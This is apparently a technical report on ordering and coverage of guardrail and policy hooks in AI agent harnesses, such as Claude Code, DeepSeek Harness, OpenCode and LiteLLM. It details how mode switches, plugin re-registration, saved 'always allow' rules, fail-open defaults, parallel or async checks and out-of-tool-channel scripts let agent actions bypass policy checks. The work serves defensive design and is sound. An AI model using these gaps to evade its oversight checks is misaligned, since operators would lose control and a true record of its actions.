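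A validator might reject any message containing the phrase "cancel payment", because the payment system would treat it as an order to cancel everything. "Cancel Acme payment" passes. A redactor then deletes the company's name for privacy, which leaves "Cancel payment". The validator has already run, so the payment system receives an order to cancel payments to all suppliers instead of one.

If a clean-up step strips punctuation after the check, 95.00 becomes 9500. A later step can also delete something the validator required, such as an invoice number that the redactor misidentifies as an account number.

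Replacing sensitive text with a marker avoids the first problem, since "Cancel [company] payment" keeps the two words apart, but the marker doesn't restore a missing invoice number.

Cutting off the end of a text is safer than deleting from the middle, because it can't join separate parts into a banned phrase. But it can still change the meaning. "Payment approved, subject to a second signature" loses its condition if the cut comes after "approved". Many harnesses routinely shorten long tool results this way to save space in the model's context.

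### The odds of a safe order

Four extensions that run one after another can run in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If one is a validator and the other three are mutators, the validator runs last in 6 of them. If the order is left to chance, the validator therefore checks the request in its final form only one time in four.

That figure is too pessimistic when some of the mutators preserve the check, since the validator has to follow only those that don't:

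| Mutators that can break the check | Safe orders out of 24 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | 24 | 100% |
| One | 12 | 50% |
| Two | 8 | 33% |
| All three | 6 | 25% |

Adding validators makes it less likely that all of them run after every harmful mutator. With two validators and three harmful mutators, there are 120 possible orders, and both validators run after all the mutators in only 12 of them, or 10%. Real pipelines don't order their extensions at random, but a validator's author who doesn't know what other people will install is in much the same position as if they did.

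### Running extensions in sequence

The simplest rule is registration order, where the harness runs extensions in the order they were listed. Orchestral, a Python framework for building agents, appears to work this way. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes hooks that run in sequence before a tool call. Each hook can approve, reject or modify the call, and the first rejection ends the chain.

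The built-in hooks that Roman and Roman list for this point only approve or reject calls. One blocks dangerous patterns, one asks the user, and one has a separate language model judge the command. If only these hooks are used, their order affects cost and convenience but can't cause an ordering fault. A fault becomes possible when a developer adds a hook that modifies calls. If that hook runs after the approval hook, the tool runs a different command from the one the user approved.

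A fixed list makes this mistake easy to find and correct if one person controls the whole list. When people install plugins separately, the list may follow installation order, and in some systems the order can change while the application runs.

Numeric priority lets each extension set its place in the running order with a number. WordPress, the website software, has long used this method. Extensions with lower numbers run earlier, the default is 10, and extensions with equal numbers run in order of registration. Reinstalling an extension doesn't change its priority, but the order is set by the extensions' developers instead of the person installing them, and each developer can't know what numbers the others will choose.

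A careful version of this design for an AI harness might run handlers in descending order of priority, skip any that fail, and lock the whole sequence so that no second request can start halfway through. The lock prevents races between requests, and skipping keeps one broken plugin from stopping everything. But if the validator has priority 100 and the currency plugin has priority 50, the validator still checks the amount before the plugin converts it. Skipping also means that the pipeline fails open when a validator fails, and that every later step receives the private text when a redactor fails.

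Another approach is to design hooks so that their order doesn't matter. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a plugin that turns a coding agent into a system for improving programs over many rounds. Its permission hooks run before every tool call and stop the agent from reading other tasks' results or the code that scores its programs. As described, these hooks only deny, so a call goes ahead only if every rule accepts it, and the verdict is the same in any order.

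EvoTrias also avoids conflicts between writers by letting only one hook write to its task list, which the agents can only read. Neither choice controls what else a user has installed. If another plugin rewrites file paths after the permission hooks have checked them, the agent could read a file that those hooks never checked. Where the benchmark allows it, Ai and colleagues also keep the scoring code in an isolated service, which protects it without depending on hooks.

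### Nested layers and fixed stages

Middleware systems often nest extensions in layers around the model. A request passes inwards through the layers, and the response passes back out in reverse order. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, adopted this order for its middleware in version 1.0 in October 2025, so the first extension in the list handles the request first and the response last.

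A validator can't be last in both directions under this rule. The innermost layer receives the request after all other extensions have changed it, but receives the response before any of them have. The reverse is true of the outermost layer. An installer who wants to check the final version of both needs two validators, or one that runs in two places.

The same difficulty appears on a larger scale in the gateway described in WSO2's *Guardrail execution order*. The gateway sits between applications and model providers and sends each request through two chains of policies. The proxy chain runs first and holds the organisation's general guardrails. The request then goes through a chain specific to one model provider, which can include transformations, authentication and further guardrails.

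WSO2 recommends the proxy chain for organisation-wide content policies. This works well for responses, because the chains run in reverse and the policies are applied after the provider chain has made its changes. On requests, the policies run before the provider chain, so they don't cover its changes. An organisation that wants to check the final request needs another guardrail at the end of the provider chain for each provider it uses.

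The gateway processes the headers (the routing and login information sent with a request) through both chains before it processes the body through either, so a provider's header policy acts before the organisation's guardrails have examined the text. For streamed responses, WSO2 describes the proxy chain handling each chunk first, which conflicts with the reversed order it gives for responses in general. An installer would have to test which order applies, because in one of them the organisation's guardrail checks each chunk before the provider's policies change it.

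Cloudera, a data-software company, leaves no such choice. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* sets out a single order for requests:

1. A content filter looks for banned words and patterns.
2. A privacy step masks personal information.
3. Custom guardrails run the customer's own code.
4. A judge examines any new tool results for hidden instructions.
5. Another judge examines the meaning of the user's request.

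After the model answers, the privacy step runs again and can mask or unmask information. Custom guardrails run next, followed by a judge for either tool calls or ordinary text.

This order makes sense because the content filter uses less compute than the semantic analysis and can stop obvious problems first. It also puts a judge after the customer's code in both directions. But the content filter doesn't run again, so if a custom guardrail adds a banned word to a request, only a judge can still catch it, and a judge of meaning may not enforce an exact word list. All custom guardrails also share one step, so their order within that step still has to be defined.

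### What happens when handlers run in parallel

Claude Code starts a hook's handlers in parallel, so a hook has no first or last handler. Anthropic warns developers that handlers may finish in any order, so no handler should rely on another having run first. The validator misses the currency plugin's change even if the plugin finishes first.

Running hooks in parallel works well for decisions, because the strictest answer is the same whatever order the answers arrive in. Similarly, Claude Code tests deny permission rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of their order in the settings, and a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

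According to Anthropic's *hooks guide*, a denial in Claude Code doesn't stop the other handlers. A handler that sends a message or writes a file will therefore do so even when the call is denied, which may surprise people used to chains that stop at the first refusal. This is useful for an audit log, because the log also records the refused calls.

Rewrites are harder to combine than decisions. When several PreToolUse handlers return new arguments for the same call, Claude Code doesn't merge them, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee which version the tool receives. Anthropic advises against having more than one handler rewrite the same tool's input.

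In this example, the pipeline has the currency plugin and a second plugin that adds a service fee of 5 to the amount it receives. The payment tool reads the final number as dollars.

| How the two plugins run | Amount paid in dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Conversion, then fee | 109.50 |
| Fee, then conversion | 110.00 |
| In parallel, and the conversion takes effect | 104.50 |
| In parallel, and the fee takes effect | 100.00 |

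When the plugins run in sequence, their order changes the result by 50 cents, but when they run in parallel, one plugin's changes are lost. Database programmers call this a lost update. It can happen even if the plugins change different fields, because each returns a complete set of arguments based on the original call.

The last row also shows that a late check can enforce its own rule but can't verify that every earlier mutator worked correctly. A validator that sees the final amount would refuse the first three payments and accept the fourth, although the fourth underpays the supplier because the conversion was lost.

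This case therefore involves two faults. The validator misses the rewrite on every run, which is an ordering fault. The rewrite that takes effect can also vary between runs, so a test that passes once may fail the next time.

Claude Code still runs some checks after the rewrite. Its permission rules catch a forbidden command that a handler introduces, and it rejects arguments that don't fit the tool's schema. But these checks are of little use for the payment limit. Permission rules can compare a parameter with an exact value or a text pattern, but Anthropic describes no way to write "more than 100".

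An installer could instead combine the conversion and the limit in one handler, whose code sets the order. The handler could also return "ask" with the new amount, so that Anthropic's permission prompt shows the user 104.50 instead of 95. Both solutions work only if no other handler rewrites the same call.

Developers can also put dependent extensions at different hooks, since the harness calls those in a fixed order. *HookEvo* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model improves an agent by rewriting its plugins, illustrates how useful this dependence can be. One handler records facts from a tool's result, and another reads them before a later tool call goes ahead. In a test of simulated household tasks, for example, the harness tracked what the agent was carrying and could stop it from leaving before it had picked up the object it needed.

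With the strongest of the three improving models, the success rate on those tasks was 33.33% when each proposal could change only one independent component and 95.41% when it could change several together. Order may not account for all of this gain, because the wider setting also allowed other changes, and the average gains with the two weaker models were much smaller. Still, the results suggest that telling everyone to write independent handlers would rule out useful combinations of changes.

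Sometimes a harness accepts a hook's rewrite and then discards it. Cursor, an AI code editor, dropped a hook's changes whenever the agent used its file-writing tool, according to the forum thread *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*. If the hook was meant to remove a password, the tool would write the password anyway. As workarounds, Cursor suggested either correcting the file after the write, which leaves the original text briefly on disk, or refusing the write and telling the agent to try again with corrected content.

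The second workaround would be useful beyond this bug. If extensions only refuse calls and state the change needed, the model makes that change in a new call, which every validator then checks. This requires an extra model response each time, and the model may get the correction wrong, so it would suit an occasional correction better than a currency conversion on every payment.

### When two extensions both ask to be last

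Only one extension can be last, and the ordering rules resolve the conflict differently:

| Rule | Where a validator sees the final request | What happens if two extensions want to be last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration order | At the end of the list | The later entry wins |
| Numeric priority | At the end of the scale | Both can choose the same extreme number, so the harness needs a second rule to break the tie |
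| Nested middleware | In the innermost layer | The inner one wins for requests and goes first for responses |
| Two chains | At the end of the provider chain | A provider policy always beats an organisation-wide one on requests |
| One fixed sequence | In the vendor's final step | The vendor's step wins, and a custom guardrail can't move behind it |
| Parallel handlers | Nowhere at the same hook | Neither is last, and if both rewrite the request, either version may take effect |

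When two extensions both need to run last, whether the conflict matters depends on what they do. Two validators can run in any order after all the mutators, because neither changes the request. A validator and a mutator have incompatible requirements unless the mutator's changes keep the check's result valid. The case for running the validator last is stronger, because it protects against the mutator's mistakes and not the other way round.

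This suggests sorting extensions first by what they do, then by number or installation date. Some systems, including Kubernetes and a proposed design for MCP interceptors, run mutation and validation in separate stages. The separation works only if the harness stops code in the validation stage from changing anything. If the harness trusts each extension's own label, a mutator can register as a validator and run last.

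Two mutators are the hardest case. Some pairs can be run repeatedly until neither makes another change. A currency plugin that relabels the amount from euros to dollars changes nothing on the second pass, but the fee plugin would add another 5 every time, so the amount would never stop changing. For plugins like these, someone has to decide what the combined result should be, because no general rule can determine whether the fee belongs before or after the conversion.

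When extensions make decisions, the one that runs last may be able to override the others. In Claude Code, a mod that handles permission checks answers after the PreToolUse handlers have finished. Anthropic lets the mod approve a call that a handler blocked or a deny rule refused if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, those refusals stand by default. The strictest-answer rule therefore holds among ordinary handlers, but on many personal machines a mod's later answer can overrule it.

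## How routine operations can leave the check out

Moving the validator behind the currency plugin fixes the 95-euro invoice only if the harness actually calls the validator. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments in a day, 15 through the payment tool and five by running a script that contacts the bank directly. If the validator's hook covers only the payment tool, its coverage is

15 ÷ 20 = 75%.

Coverage doesn't depend on whether the check is right, so even a validator with a perfect rule can have 0% coverage.

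The requirement for full coverage is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority".

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule that every access must be checked to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system has to update every remembered result when someone's authority changes. Both points matter for AI harnesses, where users restart plugins while the agent is working and click "always allow" to avoid repeated questions.

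### Measuring coverage

A check's coverage can't be measured from its own log, because the log contains only the actions that reached the check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) therefore compares the log with a second record, from a sensor in the operating system's kernel that observes what the agent's processes do. It classes each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. A "prevented" action is one that something other than the policy stopped, such as a network block.

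The test performed 15 fixed actions, seven of them tool calls. One check ran inside the harness and another at a gateway in front of the tool servers. All seven tool calls reached a check, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly, reached neither.

A control inside the kernel, by contrast, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The action it missed was a type of network message that this product didn't monitor.

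Each arrangement checked 7 of 15 actions, or 47%, and if their results can be added, the two together would check 14. The 47% depends heavily on the choice of actions, since the test used only four of the 15 paths by which Toyoda and colleagues think an agent can act. They also point out that a "checked" action is one that passed through the control, whether or not the control made the right decision.

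An installer can find gaps like these by working out where in the pipeline each check runs. It's harder to notice a gap that opens during ordinary use, while the check is still installed and running.

### A mode switch on DeepSeek Harness

In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps of this second kind. They studied five released harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents) and read the source code of fourteen independently written plugins, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode. They also ran ten of the plugins.

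For each edit that an agent attempted, the study matched the harness's record of the tool call with the user's answer, the changed file and the policy service's log. A policy record counted only if it had the same session, tool and arguments as the edit. If the policy log might have been incomplete, the study treated a missing record as inconclusive.

DeepSeek describes everything in its harness as a plugin, including models, tools and the user interface. The main experiment used two plugins from different developers. Governance, the policy plugin, sends tool calls to a policy service for a decision. Tool Approval, the approval plugin, prompts the user for one.

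By default, the harness calls such plugins in the order they registered until one answers without passing the call on. Tool Approval always does this for the tools it covers, so if it comes first, the policy service never receives calls to those tools. Two validators can safely run in either order if both run, but here the first can prevent the second from running.

Governance has an observe mode, for trying out a policy, and an enforce mode. Xia and colleagues put Governance first and confirmed that the policy evaluated an edit in observe mode. They then switched to enforce mode in the documented way. To apply the new setting, the harness removed Governance and registered it again, which placed it after Tool Approval.

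After the switch to enforcement, a programmed model attempted five edits. The policy would have blocked one, allowed two and referred two to the user. But the switch had stopped the policy from being applied to any edits, so the prohibited edit went ahead when a programmed user was asked about it and approved it.

| State of the harness | Edits the policy evaluated |
| --- | --- |
| Policy plugin first, observe mode | 1 of 1 |
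| After the switch to enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| After disabling and re-enabling the approval plugin | 5 of 5 |
| After the next switch | 0 of 5 |
| Fresh start in enforce mode | 0 of 5 |

These counts are for a single process, and each result was the same in the two or three processes tested. Disabling and re-enabling Tool Approval helped because it then registered last.

The fresh starts may be the more worrying result, because someone who installed this pair and never changed the mode would probably have had edits go unevaluated against policy from the beginning. The configuration file listed Governance first, but Tool Approval registered first in all 24 starts for which Xia and colleagues recorded the order. According to the code, each plugin registers when it finishes loading, whatever its place in the file.

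The problem also occurred with five live models that chose their own actions, not just with the programmed model. They made 28 reads and 28 edits, and the policy evaluated every read but none of the edits. Intutic, a policy plugin other than Governance, also ended up behind Tool Approval after a configuration change, and the prohibited edit went ahead in all six processes.

A different approval plugin, AgentGuard, avoided the loss because it passes a call on after the user approves it. The policy evaluated all five edits whether AgentGuard came before or after the policy plugin.

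A declared order would also have helped. OpenClaw gives its hook handlers priority numbers, so registering a plugin again wouldn't move its handlers past those with a different number. Claude Code runs its handlers in parallel, so they have no set order that registering one again could change.

### Why no component reported the loss

After the switch, both plugins were active. Governance still blocked a prohibited read because Tool Approval covered only edits in this test. The plugin manager gave no warning, and the processes that had lost policy evaluation ended with the same settings as those that had kept it.

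Each component worked, but they ran in the wrong order, and none of them was responsible for setting it. Neither plugin declared that it depended on the other, and the configuration file didn't specify an order. The policy service couldn't report the edits that bypassed it because it logs only the calls it receives, so its log would look the same if no edits had been made.

The quality of the agent's work did not show whether the policy was still in the path. In one test, live models had to add a feature to a plugin with all 390 of its existing tests still passing. One model succeeded with both the original pair and an arrangement that kept the policy in the path. After the switch, the policy had a decision on record for all 44 of the model's covered actions in that arrangement, but for none of the 19 with the original pair.

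An operator can detect that the check is missing by comparing the harness's list of calls with the policy's list of decisions. A quicker test is to attempt something the policy must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues did this before each measurement and continued only once the control had refused the action and logged the refusal.

An operator has to test the policy with the same kind of action they need it to check. Testing DeepSeek Harness with a prohibited read would have produced a correct refusal even though every edit bypassed the policy. Xia and colleagues recommend checking, after each mode switch and each fresh start, that an edit reaches the policy.

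### Saved consent that removes review

In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a single click had a similar effect. When OpenCode asks for permission, the user can allow the action once, allow it always or reject it. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, "always" saves a lasting rule for the whole project, and the tool proposes what the rule will cover. Some tools propose a pattern that matches everything. An earlier version of this documentation warned that the saved pattern may be broader than the request.

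The Permission Reviewer plugin applies a policy at this permission stage, but only to requests that OpenCode would otherwise put to the user. In four processes, Xia and colleagues had the programmed user answer "always" to one edit, which saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The policy prohibited the next edit, but OpenCode now treated it as already allowed, so the plugin didn't review it and the edit went ahead.

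In two comparison processes, the user answered "once" instead, and the policy evaluated every later edit. Revoking the saved rule also restored the reviews. The reviews stopped and resumed in the same way when each of the five live models made its own edits.

Permission Reviewer worked as documented. It reviews only edits that still need a decision, so it was a mistake to rely on it to review every edit. A user could easily make this mistake, since "always allow" sounds like it would mean fewer questions, not remove an automatic reviewer.

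Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this danger in remembered checks. Here, the saved rule stores the user's answer but also causes the policy check, which has not yet run, to be skipped. This loss of coverage differs from a binding failure, in which an approval carries over to a different call.

In OpenCode, a saved approval never overrides a deny rule in the configuration, and a separate policy layer can refuse an action even after saved approvals are applied. But both protections match actions against fixed patterns, so they can't replace a reviewer that examines the content of an edit.

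In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer about a shell command lasts for all future sessions in the repository, but one about file edits lasts only until the session ends. Xia and colleagues saved an allow rule for shell commands and then tested Hookify, a hook plugin from Anthropic. Hookify still evaluated both commands they tried and blocked the destructive one.

That fits with Claude Code running PreToolUse handlers before the permission rules. A saved approval could still bypass a validator at the later PermissionRequest hook, much as one bypassed Permission Reviewer.

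### Which arrangements kept the policy in the path

Xia and colleagues compared the original plugins with other arrangements, many of which they built themselves. They judged each against three requirements, from the weakest to the strictest:

- No prohibited edit takes effect.
- The policy decides before any edit goes ahead, and its prohibitions hold.
- The policy evaluates every edit that the agent attempts, including those that the user or another component rejects.

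A fixed deny rule can meet the first requirement without running the policy, so the absence of damage doesn't show that the policy ran. The third requirement is useful for someone tuning a policy who also wants to know how it would have evaluated the rejected edits.

| Arrangement | Tested after | No prohibited edit | Policy decides first | Every edit evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **DeepSeek Harness** | | | | |
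| Original pair of plugins | Mode switch | No | No | No |
| Harness asks the user after all plugins have run | Mode switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy plugin always registers at the front | Mode switch, fresh start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval plugin passes approved calls on | Mode switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mode changes without a new registration | Mode switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mode changes without a new registration | Fresh start | No | No | No |
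| Policy plugin packaged as a single module | Mode switch | No | No | No |
| Policy check after the chain of plugins | Mode switch | Yes | Yes | No |
| **OpenCode** | | | | |
| Original reviewer | Saved approval | No | No | No |
| Reviewer also examines edits already allowed | Saved approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy check just before the tool runs | Saved approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the repairs worked for one operation and failed for another. Changing the mode without a new registration preserved a good order through the switch but couldn't create one, so a fresh start still put the approval plugin first. When the policy plugin was packaged as a single module, it registered first in the tested starts but moved to the back at the next switch. A developer who tested either repair only against the operation that had prompted it would have thought the problem was solved.

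Among the options that needed no new code, the best was to ask the user after all the plugins had run, using DeepSeek Harness's existing approval question. In the tests, however, this required a read-only mode in which every file edit needs permission, so the live models had to request wider permission even for edits that the policy allowed. The approach also works only if no plugin ahead of the policy ends the chain.

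Putting the policy plugin at the front is simpler, but Xia and colleagues didn't test what happens when a second plugin must also register first.

The policy check after the chain evaluated four of six edits and missed the two the user had rejected. This hardly matters for safety, since those edits were never made, but it would matter to someone using the log to judge how strict the policy is.

Checks that evaluated every edit still differed in how they handled edits that needed the user's approval under the policy. On OpenCode, the study's check ran just before the tool and couldn't ask the user, so it refused those edits. ACP, a published plugin that also checks at that point, let such an edit run under the saved approval without asking again. After Xia and colleagues modified ACP to ask, it met all three requirements and followed the user's answer.

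They found that checking close to the tool had a similar advantage in Deep Agents, a harness from the makers of LangChain. Its batched review asks the user about all the calls in a model's response together, and a routing step then holds back the rejected ones. Middleware can legitimately send calls straight to the tools, which skips the routing step. On this direct route, batched review failed in four of six runs. Three calls ran before the user had seen any question, and one ran after the user had rejected it. A version that asks about each call at the point where the call executes did not fail in any of its nine runs, six of which used the direct route.

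These results show that such losses can happen in released software, but not how often they do. Xia and colleagues chose cases they expected to be revealing. The central finding is based on one pair of plugins, with a few substitutes, on a single harness. That harness is still a developer preview, and DeepSeek expects its core plugins and programming interfaces to keep changing.

Most of the comparisons used only two processes each. This matters less for the programmed runs, which are meant to repeat exactly, but it gives little idea of how well the repairs would work alongside other plugins. Xia and colleagues also corrected some analyses after collecting the data, but not the analyses of the mode switch or of asking the user after the plugins run.

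### Checks that run without the facts they need

Reapplying a plugin can do harm even when the plugin still receives every call. Airlock, another plugin for DeepSeek Harness, labels text in a conversation by whether its source is trusted. Xia and colleagues gave it a rule that denied edits while untrusted text was in the model's input.

They then changed only where Airlock writes its log. The harness replaced the plugin with a new copy, and the labels held by the old copy were lost. The new copy treated the untrusted text as the user's own words and allowed the edit. Coverage was complete because the check still ran, but it no longer had the labels its rule depended on.

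A second plugin, RiskProof, lost its labels at the switch from observe to enforce mode. A comment in its own code predicted this.

Labels could also disappear when the harness shortened a long conversation by summarizing the older part and keeping the recent part word for word. Summaries inherited the untrusted label correctly, but Airlock missed untrusted text in the recent part because the harness had renamed some of the fields Airlock reads.

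One repair made Airlock recognize the new names, but the labels vanished again the next time the harness reapplied the plugin. A second repair rebuilt the labels from the harness's own history at each decision and kept working after both operations. It failed 41 of Airlock's 390 tests because the simulated harness in those tests lacked a function that the repair needed.

A third design kept no labels and refused any edit when it couldn't trace a summary's sources. It blocked all eight prohibited edits, but also all four legitimate ones. A test that counted only prohibited edits would have given this design a perfect score.

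Out-of-date information also caused a problem in a plugin for teams of agents on OpenCode. A member that had shut down could still read new items on a shared board because the plugin relied on a stored list of members. Restarting the plugin fixed this, whereas restarting Airlock caused its problem, so no general rule about restarting plugins would have been right for both.

### One policy at four enforcement points

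In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) asked whether a policy means the same thing wherever a harness applies it. Shaw built and tested Oathpost, a system in which a single service makes all the decisions. Requests can reach that service from a wrapper in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a network proxy, or a coding agent's hook.

The test used 1,540 cases that the service could decide. Some came with Oathpost, but Shaw generated most by systematically varying the inputs. The wrapper was the standard of comparison.

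| Enforcement point | Cases compared with the wrapper | Same outcome | No decision | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper in the agent's code | Standard | Standard | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 347 | 5 | 43.9 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 1,173 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 345 | 0 | 91.8 ms |

The outcomes matched in all 1,865 cases where a comparison was possible. This result is strong but unsurprising, because the same service decided every case.

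The exceptions were five cases in which the hook never contacted the service. Each request contained an integer of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). Before sending a request, the hook measured its length with a software package that can't handle integers that large, and it treated the package's error as meaning the request was too long. The other three enforcement points sent the same requests to the service, which denied them because the integer was over the policy's limit of 100.

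If the session was set to fail closed, Oathpost refused the call but kept no record of a decision. If it was set to fail open, the hook returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles whose policy is in enforce mode.

The coding agent's own permission checks still apply after a silent hook, so the call might or might not have run. Shaw tested the hook with a stand-in for the decision service and without a real coding agent, so the test couldn't show which.

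Most of the 1,540 cases never reached the comparison at the hook or the gateway. The hook couldn't carry 1,188 of them, or 77%, because the requests it was able to send lacked something the case required, such as a network destination. That figure makes hooks look worse than they probably are. Shaw attributes 857 of those cases to the way the test drove the hook, and 878 of the gateway's 1,195 to the same cause. Without them, the shares are much closer:

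| Enforcement point | Cases it couldn't carry | Of these, limits of the enforcement point itself | Share of 1,540 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hook | 1,188 | 331 | 21% |
| MCP gateway | 1,195 | 317 | 21% |
| Network proxy | 367 | 367 | 24% |

The split comes from reading the code, not from further tests. The shares also depend on the mix of cases, more than half of which concern network destinations, so they are weak evidence of what share of an agent's everyday calls a hook can handle.

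A missing detail can silently disable a rule. If a call arrives without a destination, Oathpost marks a rule about destinations as not applicable and allows the call. A company could write a list of approved sites but place a gateway in front of its MCP server without configuring destinations there. Every call would still reach the check, as with Airlock, but the list would not restrict any destinations.

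Comparing decisions alone often doesn't reveal this kind of loss. Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests on their way to the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases the outcome didn't change, and only comparing the sent request with the original revealed the fault. The policy at the time didn't depend on the missing arguments, but a rule added later could.

### The claim that hooks can't be bypassed

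*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes software for mobile networks and tests it on real radio equipment. The system runs on Claude Code and uses hooks to stop unsafe actions before they reach the equipment. The paper calls these hooks a "non-bypassable policy plane".

This claim has some merit. The harness calls the hooks, so the model can't decide to skip them, and text that misleads the model doesn't change the hook's code. The Hookify test suggests that saved consent doesn't remove a Claude Code hook either. Claude Code runs its handlers in parallel, so the reordering that defeated the policy on DeepSeek Harness wouldn't matter among them.

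A hook on tool calls checks only those calls. GENESIS agents do much of their work by starting scripts, and a hook that approves the command to start a script doesn't automatically check what the script does afterwards. In Toyoda and colleagues' test, the actions that bypassed the harness's checks were those outside the tool-call channel.

The check also depends on the hook working. A handler with a correct policy can still fail on an unusual input, such as Shaw's large integers, and Claude Code's command handlers fail open by default. Defects in the harness can also prevent hooks from being called, as a published OpenClaw advisory records.

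Aghayev and colleagues call hooks the least portable part of their design, because harnesses offer different events and different ways to block an action. Moving the same policy from Claude Code to DeepSeek Harness could place it after an approval plugin that ends the chain before the policy runs. Their experiments measure whether GENESIS produces working network features, and at what cost, so "non-bypassable" is a design goal rather than a tested result. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the model's text can't override a Claude Code hook on the tool calls the hook covers, as long as the handler runs and fails closed.

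## Checks that run alongside the model, and checks on its output

A validator can finish too late even if it receives every request in its final form. If it runs concurrently, it starts at the same time as the model, so the model may write text or call a tool before the check is done.

A check that runs alongside the model can finish too late to prevent an action. Unlike a check-then-use race, this failure doesn't require anything to change between the check and the use. For example, the validator and the model can read the same request to pay an invoice, and the validator can correctly reject it after the model has already paid.

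Suppose a check takes 400 milliseconds (ms), and the model produces its first text 250 ms after it starts and calls the payment tool at 300 ms.

| Design | First text shown | Payment starts | What has happened if the check refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check first, then start the model | 650 ms | 700 ms | Nothing |
| Start both, hold the whole reply | 400 ms | 400 ms | The model has read the prompt |
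| Start both, hold only the payment | 250 ms | 400 ms | The user has also had 150 ms of text |
| Start both, hold nothing | 250 ms | 300 ms | The payment has also been running for 100 ms |

In the last design, a payment that takes less than 100 ms is complete before the refusal arrives.

Holding only the payment delays it by 100 ms, compared with 400 ms for checking first. In general the delay is

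max(0, time the check takes − time until the first irreversible action).

An agent that plans for several seconds before its first payment would therefore lose no time waiting for this check. The remaining drawback is that the user may see text that the check later rejects.

### What running in parallel saves

Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, which documents a Python add-on for agents, explains that when a guardrail runs alongside the model instead of before it, the total delay is the longer of their two times rather than the sum. With a 400 ms check and a model that takes 2 seconds, the user waits 2 seconds instead of 2.4.

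Running a check alongside the model saves little time when the check is fast. Kong's *AI Lakera Guard*, the documentation for a gateway plugin that sends text to the detection service Lakera Guard, includes a sample log entry in which the check took 72 ms. One log entry isn't a benchmark, but few people would notice a delay of that size. Checks that use their own language model can take much longer.

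"Parallel" can also mean that several guardrails run at the same time as each other. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* describes this arrangement, in which the delay is the slowest guardrail's time instead of the sum of all their times. If one guardrail refuses the request, Traefik cancels the rest. The model still doesn't start until the checks have finished.

### Holding back the reply

LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and model providers. According to LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails*, its during_call mode sends a request to the model and to a detection service in parallel, then holds the response until the detector's result arrives. The user never sees a refused reply, and an agent that runs its own tools behind the gateway can't act on the tool calls in it.

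Holding the reply doesn't undo what the model has already done. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, which covers another detection service, warns that a refusal doesn't cancel the running model call, so the operator pays for an answer that nobody receives. It recommends checks before and after the call for blocking, and during_call only for monitoring.

The model's provider has also received the prompt by then. A detector meant to keep a customer's account number inside the company has failed, even though the user sees no reply. Redactors have the same problem. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes during_call as reliable for blocking a bad request, but warns that edits may not be applied before the request is sent.

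LiteLLM can also run MCP tools itself, and its *MCP Guardrails* includes a `during_mcp_call` mode that checks a call while the tool executes. The gateway can then withhold the tool's result, but it can't undo an action the tool has already taken, such as a payment. One example configuration blocks card numbers before the call and lists `during_mcp_call` as an alternative, but only the earlier check keeps the number from reaching the tool.

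According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, starts input guardrails alongside the model and its tool calls by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a guardrail trips. A developer can set `runInParallel` to false to make the guardrail finish before the model starts.

The input examples there and in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* both turn parallel execution off, so a developer who copies them gets a blocking check, although the default is parallel. The second guide recommends parallel guardrails when low latency matters more than "avoiding speculative work". That phrase fits wasted tokens, but it understates the effect of a payment made before the check finishes.

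A developer can keep the fast parallel check and protect the payment separately, with a guardrail on the payment tool or a human approval step that pauses the run. However, tool guardrails cover only function tools, not tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for using a computer, running shell commands and applying patches.

Claude Code normally waits for its PreToolUse handlers, but a shell-command handler can run in the background if its author sets it to "async". Anthropic says such a handler can't block anything, because the action has already completed. The setting that makes other handlers fail closed has no effect on it. An ordinary handler can also fail to block a call if it exits and leaves the decision to a background process. Claude Code stops reading output soon after the handler exits, and a denial that arrives later doesn't block the call.

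When another application hosts Claude Code and answers its permission requests, PermissionRequest handlers run alongside that application, and the first decision applies. A quick approval can therefore take effect before a slower validator refuses, unlike at PreToolUse, where the strictest answer applies.

### Streaming an answer before the check is finished

Checking the output delays the user much more than checking the prompt. Most chat applications stream an answer, showing the text as the model writes it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a simple timing test of 20 requests to GPT-4o. On average, the first text arrived after 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. A check that needs the whole answer eliminates that 3.1-second advantage and adds its own running time.

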